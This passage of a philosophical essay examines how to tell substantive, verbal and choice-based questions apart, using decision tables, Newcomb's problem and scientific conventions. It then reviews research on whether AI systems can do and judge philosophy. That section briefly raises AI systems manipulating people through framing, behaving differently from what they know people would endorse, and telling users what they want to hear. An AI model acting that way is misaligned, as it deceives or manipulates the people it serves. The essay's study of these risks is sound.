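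Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths), replied in the comments that Dai probably overestimates the difficulty. He guessed that Dai was confusing uncertainty about a problem that has an objective solution with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. His example was the disagreement between philosophers who believe in objective reasons for action and followers of Wittgenstein, who want philosophy to clarify questions rather than build theories. Gloor thinks these are two different games and that a philosopher has to pick one.

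When another commenter suggested that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. His earlier essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* offers a different explanation of why philosophers stay unsure for so long. It describes philosophy as a very general but painfully slow way of solving problems, so that a person could spend a lifetime on a problem without gaining much confidence in an answer. If so, we should expect philosophers to hesitate for a long time even when a question has an answer.

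The two returned to the subject in the comments on a later post, *Reminder*, about whether morality is an unsolved problem. Gloor argued that there is no neutral position, because anyone who thinks about how to reason is already reasoning in some way, and that without some commitments the reasoning never reaches a conclusion. Dai asked why anyone should lock in basic assumptions about reasoning now, when people may later be able to find out what they would conclude after a hundred years of thinking from different assumptions. He also asked whether Gloor would have advised people a thousand years ago to lock in theirs. Gloor answered that this might just be how his brain works, since he doubted he could have put the same energy into philosophy while expecting to stay uncertain about most of it. He added that he didn't want to be uncertain about whether to reason in a way that seems nonsensical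 to him.

Gloor's distinction is sound, but his diagnosis of Dai assumes that nothing makes one way of reasoning correct, which Dai can reasonably doubt. Gloor (2022) allows for this kind of doubt in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, where he proposes replacing the broad notion of moral uncertainty with three narrower ones, including uncertainty about whether moral realism is true. Gloor is also right that Dai has to use some method while he waits, but Dai can watch for errors in that method and doesn't have to promise to keep it.

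To find out whether we are uncertain or undecided, we can imagine learning every relevant fact and ask whether we would still hesitate. A traveller who is undecided about her holiday would still hesitate after reading every guidebook, though perhaps less, because some of her doubts were about the weather. The test is less reliable for questions about consciousness, where people disagree about what "every relevant fact" includes. In such cases we may have to act without knowing which state we are in.

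### When it is worth looking for an answer

We can treat the kind of a question as one more thing to be uncertain about, and ask whether looking for an answer is worth the trouble. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a question is substantive. If it is, an inquiry has a 50% chance of finding the answer, and the answer is worth 100. The inquiry costs 10 whether or not it succeeds. For simplicity, suppose also that it gains nothing if the question is verbal or a matter of choice. The expected gain is

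0.25 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 2.5.

The inquiry is therefore just worth starting, although the question is probably not substantive and the inquiry has only a one-in-eight chance of success. With these values, it breaks even when the chance that the question is substantive is 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 20%. This threshold is more useful than the expected gain, because people who can't say whether the chance is 25% or 35% may still agree that it is above 20%.

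| Case | Chance it is substantive | Chance of finding the answer | Worth of the answer | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 25% | 50% | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Strong signs that it is verbal | 10% | 50% | 100 | 10 | −5 |
| No promising way to find out | 25% | 10% | 100 | 10 | −7.5 |
| Mistakes are easy to correct later | 25% | 50% | 20 | 10 | −7.5 |
| Mistakes are permanent | 25% | 50% | 400 | 10 | 40 |
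| Mistakes are permanent, but it is almost certainly verbal | 5% | 50% | 400 | 10 | 0 |

Deflating early is reasonable in the second, third and fourth cases, but we have strong evidence that the question is verbal only in the second. In the third we are giving up on a question that may well have an answer, and in the fourth we are postponing the question. Calling the question "just semantics" misdescribes the decision in the third and fourth cases.

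The example also shows why the easy tests should come first. Suppose that trying the method of elimination takes 1 unit of effort and always shows correctly whether the question is substantive. We then carry out the full inquiry only in the 25% of cases where it can succeed, so the expected gain is 0.25 × (0.5 × 100 − 10) − 1, or 9. No real test is that accurate, so suppose instead that it wrongly dismisses one in five substantive questions and wrongly lets through one in five of the others. The expected benefit is then 0.25 × 0.8 × 50, or 10. We carry out the full inquiry 35% of the time, which takes 3.5 units of effort on average, and the test takes 1. The expected gain is 5.5, still more than twice the gain from starting the full inquiry at once.

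For an old philosophical question, 50% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of success. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took part in both 2009 and 2020, and found that most net swings toward or away from a view were under 2%. Changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but Bourget and Chalmers take the results to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. Asked about progress in philosophy, 46.6% of respondents said there is a little, 41.7% said a lot and 3.8% said none. The chance may be higher for a new question, or for an old one approached with a new method.

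One danger of this way of thinking is that anyone can justify endless inquiry by claiming that the stakes are enormous. If the answer were worth a million, even a one in ten thousand chance that the question is substantive would seem to justify pursuing it. People who make such a claim should say what we would lose by getting the answer wrong and how the proposed inquiry could find the right one. If they can't describe any way of finding it, the chance of success may be small enough to offset the high stakes.

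### Decisions that cannot be undone

The value of an answer depends partly on when we need it. If we can correct the mistake later, wrongly dismissing a question today merely delays the answer, but if we can't, we may lose all of the answer's value.

Biologists have long disagreed about whether the red wolf of the southeastern United States is a separate species or a cross between grey wolves and coyotes. Part of the dispute is about ancestry, which DNA can help to settle. Another part is about how much interbreeding a species may have in its past, which is largely a matter of choice. An official might decide that the whole dispute is over the word "species" and end the wolf's legal protection. If biologists later show that the animal had a long separate history, it may be too late to save it. An official who keeps the protection while biologists study the question can still end it afterwards.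 But ranchers and other animals may suffer in the meantime, so the size of that harm matters too.

Dai's advice to wait is most convincing for permanent decisions. A philosopher who adopts a rule of reasoning for her next book can abandon it in the one after, but a community that forbids anyone to question the rule may never find out that it was wrong. Gloor's advice to commit is more convincing when the commitment is easy to revise and no progress is possible without it.

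### Splitting the question

We can divide some questions into parts and classify each part separately. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is a good example. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already prepared two boxes, and you can take both or only the opaque one. The clear box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. In the 2020 survey, 39.0% of respondents would take both boxes, 31.2% would take one, and 30.2% gave another answer.

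Dai cites the popularity of taking both boxes as evidence that people do a lot of bad philosophy, so he seems to regard the question as substantive. A commenter on Dai's post tentatively suggested that the two sides may be answering different questions. One side asks which decision is most useful in the situation, and the other asks which decision follows from the most useful general method for making decisions. We can test this suggestion by separating the two questions and writing down what would change our mind about each.

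| Part of the question | Provisional kind | What would overturn the classification or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Given what is already in the boxes, which choice pays more? | Substantive, and settled: taking both pays $1,000 more | Learning that the choice can still change the contents |
| Who leaves with more on average? | Substantive, and settled: those who take one box average $990,000, and those who take both average $11,000 | Learning that the predictor does hardly better than chance |
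| Which choice does the word "rational" describe? | Probably verbal | Signs that both sides use the word for the same thing |
| What should you do? | Unclear | An argument that moves people who already agree about the other parts |

Both sides can accept the first two rows, and the commenter's suggestion deals well with the third. But a person facing the boxes still has to take one or two, and people who agree about everything else give her different advice. Splitting the question spares us from arguing about the payoffs and keeps us from calling the whole problem verbal because one part of it is. It doesn't settle whether this disagreement over advice is a bedrock dispute about what she ought to do or a choice between two policies.

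### Keeping a record

When we set a question aside, it is worth writing down the last column of the table for it, along with the provisional kind, the reason for choosing that kind and what would overturn it. Otherwise we may forget whether we dismissed the question for lack of evidence or because we had found two meanings in it. For example, anyone who had noted why Poincaré regarded atoms as a mere convenience would have known that Perrin's results were a reason to reconsider.

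It also helps to choose conventions that other people can reverse. A museum that labels a bird only with its species makes later biologists rely on its classification. If the label also gives the place, date and measurements, and the museum keeps the skin, biologists can reclassify the bird under a different definition. Philosophers can similarly describe a case fully before they say whether it is a case of knowledge.

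Conventions become harder to reverse as more people rely on them. In the 1740s Benjamin Franklin called one kind of electric charge positive and the other negative, without knowing what carried it. When physicists identified the electron in 1897, its charge turned out to be negative, so the electrons in a wire move in the opposite direction to the conventional current. This confuses students, and Franklin could have chosen the other way round, but rewriting every textbook and circuit diagram would be more trouble than it is worth. If we suspect that a convention may need changing, we should try it on a small scale first or set a date to review it.

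### Whether the question about kinds is itself verbal

What kind of question we face is itself a question, and it may be verbal or a matter of choice. Becker thinks the dispute over defining "verbal dispute" is verbal, and Gloor thinks the disagreement about objective reasons is a matter of choice. If we have to classify each question before answering it, we seem to have to classify the question of how to classify it first, and so on without end.

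We can try the usual test on the labels themselves. Suppose one person calls Ann and Ben's argument about Pluto verbal and another calls it a matter of choice. If they stop using both labels, they may find that they agree about what Ann and Ben know and what would end the argument. If so, they disagreed only about the words "verbal" and "choice", and they can ignore the disagreement. But they may still disagree about whether Ann and Ben would stop arguing if they had separate words for the two categories. They can find out by giving Ann and Ben the words and seeing whether the argument stops.

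A few disagreements about what kind of question is being asked depend on the subject itself. Dennett and Chalmers's disagreement about mice, for example, depends on what consciousness is. In these cases, asking what kind of question it is leads back to the original question, not to an endless series of further ones.

We also don't have to justify every step before taking it. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise saying that the conclusion follows. The tortoise then asks for a further premise about that one, and so on without end. People who reason successfully apply a rule at some point without first adding it to the premises. A commenter under Dai's post suggests something similar about theories of philosophy, comparing them to compilers, the programs that translate code into a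 form a computer can run. Programmers can use an early version of a compiler to build a better one. We can likewise use a rough distinction between kinds of question to examine particular disputes, then use what we learn to improve the distinction. The result may still be wrong, since a bad early version may pass on its faults.

Choosing a standard for what counts as "substantive" is different from choosing which questions meet it. A sceptic might overlook this difference and object that, because we choose the standard, whether any question is substantive is up to us. French scientists chose the length of the metre in the 1790s, but nobody can choose how many of those metres high a given tower is. Similarly, Chalmers and Sider draw the line around substantive questions in different places, but once we know which line someone is using, it is usually not up to us on which side a dispute falls.

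The objection is more serious for the questions about existence that divided the respondents to the survey. A heavyweight realist and a follower of Carnap can each explain the other's view as a mistake about what kind of question is being asked, and they share no standard for deciding between the explanations. Someone who can't tell which of them is right can still check whether the answer affects what she has to do. A carpenter will make the same table either way, and a philosopher writing about tables can say which of her conclusions would still hold if the other side were right.

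## AI systems judging what kind of question is being asked

People now put philosophical questions to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce replies. A model may treat a matter of choice as a fact and give someone a confident answer to a question that was hers to decide. It may also persuade her to stop looking for the answer to a substantive question by treating the question as verbal. People make the same mistakes, but a widely used model can repeat one in millions of conversations.

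Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI systems whose values change as they reflect. Such systems would have to work out which moral questions have answers to find and which require somebody to choose.

### Extending a concept to new cases

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), compares philosophy to a familiar problem in machine learning. A system trained on one range of examples may behave unpredictably on examples outside it. Similarly, we know how to apply "honest" or "harmful" to ordinary cases, and philosophers try to work out how to extend such words to strange ones. AI systems will face many decisions that no human has faced, so they will have to extend our concepts too.

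Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks there may be no objectively correct way to make some of these extensions. For example, people could extend their existing moral practices in several ways to decide whether we may use pigs for medical experiments. They may still care which way an AI system adopts, because one of them is "ours", even if nobody can describe it well. Carlsmith therefore writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy, while leaving open that there is a correct kind.

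Manipulation is his main example of a concept that AI systems could extend badly, with permanent consequences. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but people are less sure about emotional rhetoric. A very capable system might predict and control people's reactions far better than any advertiser. Suppose it can tell that Ana will approve a plan if she reads about the benefits first and reject it if she reads about the risks first. It has to present the benefits and risks in some order, and our ordinary concept of manipulation gives little guidance about which order is acceptable.

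The system can't always ask people what to do. Carlsmith points out that the situation may be too complicated to explain, that there may be no time, and that the wording of the question may determine the answer. The wording problem is worse if what counts as manipulation is partly a matter of choice, because Ana's decision is then supposed to settle the question, and a system that picks the wording has largely made that decision for her. If the question were factual, her answer would only be evidence, and the system could allow for the effect of the wording.

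Carlsmith doesn't think every borderline case is important. Someone who values life may find that there is no answer to whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but whatever makes the case borderline may also make it matter less. He adds that nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives.

Carlsmith divides the challenge into capability and disposition. A system has the capability if it can do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it does philosophy that way. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability, so he worries more about the disposition. For example, a system might predict exactly how people would apply the word "manipulation" after careful thought, but follow another standard when it talks to them. The same division applies to judging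 what kind of question is being asked. When tested, a model may correctly label the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet a matter of choice, but it may still tell a child that scientists discovered Pluto isn't a planet.

Carlsmith also notes that when two philosophers apply a concept differently, it isn't always clear whether they started with different concepts or extended the same one in different ways. Their dispute may be verbal if they started with different concepts, but substantive or a matter of choice if they disagree about how to extend a shared one. An AI system that has learned from both philosophers' writings would have the same difficulty telling these cases apart.

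### Whether anyone could check the reasoning

Wei Dai doubts that people understand philosophical method well enough to check whether an AI system is using it properly. His essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators of the time often drew with four or six fingers. Anyone can recognize a badly drawn hand, developers can photograph as many real ones as they need, and the anatomy is well understood. In philosophy, however, good examples are slow to produce, nobody has a clear account of the principles, and it is hard to tell whether a system has improved.

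Dai adds in the comments that a partial improvement could be dangerous. When he wrote, almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy, but if the systems came to seem much better at it than they were, many people might start trusting them and could be hard to dissuade. In 2026 the research organisation Forethought interviewed him about whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before we can trust AI systems to answer crucial questions about the long-run future.

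Another commenter asked Dai how anyone could train a system to do good philosophy when an admirer of Jacques Derrida and an analytic philosopher may each deny that the other is doing philosophy. Dai hoped to understand what both traditions are doing before deciding between them. He guessed that if nobody manages this in time, AI developers will choose the training texts according to their own taste. Users might then mistake the developers' taste for a finding about what good philosophy is.

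In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai argues that people disagree so much about philosophy that much of it must be wrong. This follows only if the disagreements are substantive. Both sides in a verbal dispute may be right, and people who disagree over a matter of choice may have made no mistake. Anyone estimating how much bad philosophy a model has learned from its training texts therefore needs to know what kinds of dispute those texts contain.

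Followers of Wittgenstein have more reason for hope. Language models already help people write more clearly, and the companies that sell them have good commercial reasons to keep making them better at this. If philosophy is only the clarification of language, AI systems may soon be very good at philosophy.

AI systems could help with disputes like the one about the squirrel, but the same skill could lead them to make deflating errors. Asked whether mice are conscious, a model might offer one definition on which they are and another on which they aren't, without raising the question of whether mice feel anything. Whether this answer clarifies the question or avoids it depends on whether Dennett or Chalmers is right about consciousness.

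### What graders and agreement could show

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models below philosophy doctoral students but above most undergraduates, and describes two ways to improve them.

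One proposal is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on their reasoning, not on whether they reach the graders' own conclusions. Developers would use the grades to build better systems, which would then grade their successors, and so on. The proposal relies on the idea that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. In a Forethought podcast with Adelstein, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that systems can evaluate themselves this way as well as the plan requires.

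In the other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simplicity. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as questions in mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if very different approaches led to similar answers, this would be evidence that they were tracking the truth.

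He has doubts about both proposals. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, so the ladder could lead in several directions. Good reasoning about checkable questions may also not be enough in ethics, which may require the right starting intuitions.

His post doesn't discuss what the proposals would show about a matter of choice, so the table and the next few paragraphs are this report's own analysis of the proposals.

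| Result | If the question is substantive | If it is a matter of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Graders rate a system's reasoning highly | Its answer is more likely to be true, provided that the graders recognize good reasoning | It describes the options and their effects well, but another option may be just as reasonable |
| Differently built systems agree | They may have found the same fact, or they may share an error | They may share a convention or a purpose |
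| A system does best on checkable questions | Its methods may work here too | It may predict the effects of each option, but people still have to decide which effects they want |

Agreement among AI systems is especially easy to misread. If ten systems all said that Pluto isn't a planet, this would show that they had learned the astronomers' definition. Systems might even agree on a convention that none of them had learned. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station, although no meeting place was the correct one.

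One way to tell a shared convention from a shared discovery is to change the convention in the training texts. A system that learned only from astronomy books written before 2006 would probably count Pluto as a planet, but it would give much the same figure for Pluto's mass as a system that learned from newer books. The test can mislead if the older books also lack evidence. A system that knew only the chemistry of 1850 might give a different answer about atoms, even though that question is substantive. Developers would have to give both systems the same evidence before comparing their answers.

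Training each generation of AI systems on the answers that graders prefer could strengthen a preference that nobody intended. Suppose that graders compare equally good answers and choose the one that calls a question verbal three times out of five. The odds that an answer calls the question verbal might then rise by half with each generation. Starting from even odds, they would reach 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, after five generations, so about 88% of answers would call the question verbal even though no grader had found a new reason to think so. A slight preference for confident answers could have the opposite effect.

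Shulman's plan has a problem with questions that may depend on a framework, because we would have to settle what kind of question each one is before we could decide how much the winning system's record supports its answer. Suppose the system believes in whatever its most successful scientific theories mention. Since those theories mention numbers, it would say that numbers exist. Quine would count the system's success in science as support for that answer, but Carnap wouldn't.

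Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that moral facts depend on what people would value under ideal conditions. He thinks this would make them easier for an AI system to find, since we can check predictions about what people would care about. But predicting someone's choice is different from making it for her. There may also be no single choice to predict, if her choice would depend on which arguments she heard first.

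### Finding hidden disagreements in conversations

The largest relevant measurement concerns people who only seem to agree. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, describe a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging it. The lead means an old program written in the language Lua. The engineer agrees but spends a week studying PyTorch, its modern successor.

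Liu and colleagues tested whether language models can expose such differences. A model reads a conversation and a short description of each speaker's job, then writes multiple-choice questions. The speakers answer separately, and different answers may reveal a disagreement they hadn't noticed. This is like asking two philosophers about particular cases before comparing their definitions, except that the model has to find the right cases.

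The researchers had GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, write 300 test conversations around disagreements it had planned in advance, so they would know which disagreements each conversation contained. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the speakers. GPT-5.4 also removed questions that repeated an earlier one, asked about something the speakers had openly debated, or produced different answers only because of their wording. The researchers sorted the planned disagreements by type, along with 116 disagreements that participants in 18 real work meetings had confirmed.

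| Type | What the speakers differ about | Test conversations | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a word or phrase means | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Referential | Which particular thing they are talking about | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| Criterial | The standard for having reached a shared goal | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Scopal | How much a task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Presuppositional | What one of them takes for granted | 4.8% | 7.8% |
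| Procedural | How to carry out the plan | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Other | | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The share of definitional disagreements in the test conversations is partly a result of the design. Every conversation had to include at least one definitional disagreement, and the 60 conversations that human annotators checked had an average of four planned disagreements each. That rule alone would make about a quarter of the planned disagreements definitional. The 18.1% from real meetings is better evidence about people, although it counts only disagreements that the models exposed. Chalmers might also count some of the non-definitional disagreements as verbal. For example, two colleagues may agree that a report must be "thorough" but apply different standards, and later argue about whether the report is thorough.

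The next table gives recall, the share of planned definitional disagreements that each model found. It also gives F1, a score that is high only if a model finds many of the planned disagreements of every type and asks few useless questions. The models wrote their questions directly in one version of the test, while in another they first picked the four expressions most likely to have several interpretations and asked about those.

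| Model | Definitional disagreements found | F1, asking directly | F1, looking for ambiguous expressions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 49.5% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.2% | 43.0% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 28.0% | 12.7% |
| IoA-Prober-8B, which the researchers trained for this task | 49.1% | 51.8% | Not tested |

Every tested model did worse when it looked for ambiguous expressions. GPT-5.4 often listed general senses of an expression and put both speakers' interpretations under the same one. In the Torch example, that would be like asking whether the lead meant software or a lamp. A model could make the same mistake with "free will" by listing dictionary senses and missing the difference between how two particular philosophers use the term.

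The models did much better when Liu and colleagues showed them the speakers' private goals and assumptions. GPT-5.4's F1 score, for example, rose from 49.5% to 82.0%. Missing information seems to have held it back more than poor reasoning did. This is a reason for a model to ask people what they mean before it decides whether their dispute is verbal.

In the real meetings, the specially trained model exposed an average of 2.89 disagreements that participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. So the method works outside artificial conversations, but philosophical disputes are still different, because people often can't say what they mean by "knowledge", whereas the engineer can say which Torch he had in mind. The test also ends once it has found a difference, and doesn't check whether people would still disagree substantively after clearing it up.

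### Separating facts from meanings

A smaller study, Allen and Groth's *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (2025), comes closer to testing whether AI systems can judge what kind of question is being asked, because it tries to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about words. It compared language models with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as three-part statements such as "chocolate, made from material, sugar".

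In July 2024, researchers gave nine models 250 statements from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, each with a matching Wikipedia summary. The models had to judge whether each statement was true and explain why. When a model rejected a statement, GPT-4o judged from the explanation whether the disagreement was about meaning.

The nine models each rejected between 10.4% and 50.4% of the statements. GPT-4o found disagreements about meaning in 4.0% to 26.4% of all the statements, depending on the model, with an average of 9.7%. Across all nine models, it found such disagreements in 219 of 554 rejections, or about 40%.

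One model rejected the statement that Mary II followed James II as ruler of England because she had replaced him after he was deposed. The statement that chocolate is made from sugar was also rejected, because the summary described sugar as something people add to make sweet chocolate, not as a primary ingredient. The method of elimination supports GPT-4o's verdict on both, because without the phrases "followed by" and "made from material", the model and the database could agree about who took the throne after James and what goes into sweet chocolate.

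However, no human checked GPT-4o's verdicts overall. Allen and Groth acknowledge that some of the supposed disagreements about meaning may come from models misreading the summary or making things up. They propose a larger benchmark in which people would say whether they disagree with each statement's facts or with the meaning of its terms. The results come from only a first attempt, with models that are now old. The statements are also much easier to interpret than most philosophical claims, and the study has no category for matters of choice.

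### Judging philosophical arguments

Other studies use philosophical material but test a different skill. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics and decision theory. The aim was to improve reasoning about questions that have no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one. People can still judge how good an objection is, so human experts rated each critique for qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity.

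One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so he ought to marry her. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so even someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. Claude Opus 4 rated the critique at 0.9. A better critique, which the experts rated at 1, is that the moral claim comes in with the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true means accepting her moral beliefs too.

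Anyone looking for a verbal dispute has to notice whether a sentence uses a word or only reports somebody else's use of it, so mistakes about this distinction are relevant here. More capable models generally agreed more closely with the experts, but letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help. Cooper and colleagues did not test whether the models can tell what kind of question a text is about. Researchers could adapt their method to do so by having experts rate both justified and unjustified critiques that dismiss a dispute as merely verbal.

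Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had a language model impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers who had taken part in a survey about scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. One of the survey's 30 statements resembles Carnap's view. It is that physicists postulate electrons as real within their models, and that it makes no sense to ask whether electrons exist outside them. On average, the model's answers were similar to the people's, but they leaned slightly less towards realism and were more consistent with one another across related statements. The study tests how well a model imitates a group's opinions, which a model could do perfectly without being able to tell whether the question about electrons depends on a framework.

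### Whether models avoid or invent answers

A model may habitually answer "it depends what you mean", or habitually answer with confidence, whatever the question. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reports interviews in which philosophers complained about the first habit. They found that models were imprecise, changed their answers too readily and avoided making judgements. Some felt the models told users what they wanted to hear. These are impressions of older models, and the interviews can't show whether training caused the behaviour.

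Training may affect how well AI systems make these judgements. Cooper and colleagues suggest that training a model to please users could worsen its philosophical judgement, and that safety training could make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas, but they didn't test either suggestion. Liu and colleagues showed that training can improve a related skill. After their training, Qwen3-8B found nearly twice as many definitional disagreements as before. They rewarded the model for finding differences that were really there, rather than for sounding careful.

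A good answer often does more than point out that a word is unclear. One critique in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues concerns approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of. It accepts that there is no objective standard for "approval", then describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally and hates a third. If she is sure the third will lose, she has a reason to vote only for her favourite. So the system can reward strategic voting whichever definition of "approval" she uses.

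A short search found no published test of whether language models correctly classify philosophical questions as substantive, verbal or matters of choice. Such a test would have to describe particular disputes, because the same sentence can ask a verbal question in one dispute and a substantive question in another. If half the disputes were verbal and half substantive, a model that called every dispute verbal would score only 50%. The cases would also have to be new, because a model's training data could include known examples such as James's answer about the squirrel.

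Researchers could test disposition as well as capability by giving a model the original questions without mentioning kinds of question, and seeing whether it asks what the speaker means when it needs to. They could score answers in clear cases like the squirrel dispute, but not in a case like consciousness in mice, because Chalmers and Dennett would disagree about which answers are right. In such a case, they could only check whether the model describes both positions accurately and gives reasons for its classification.
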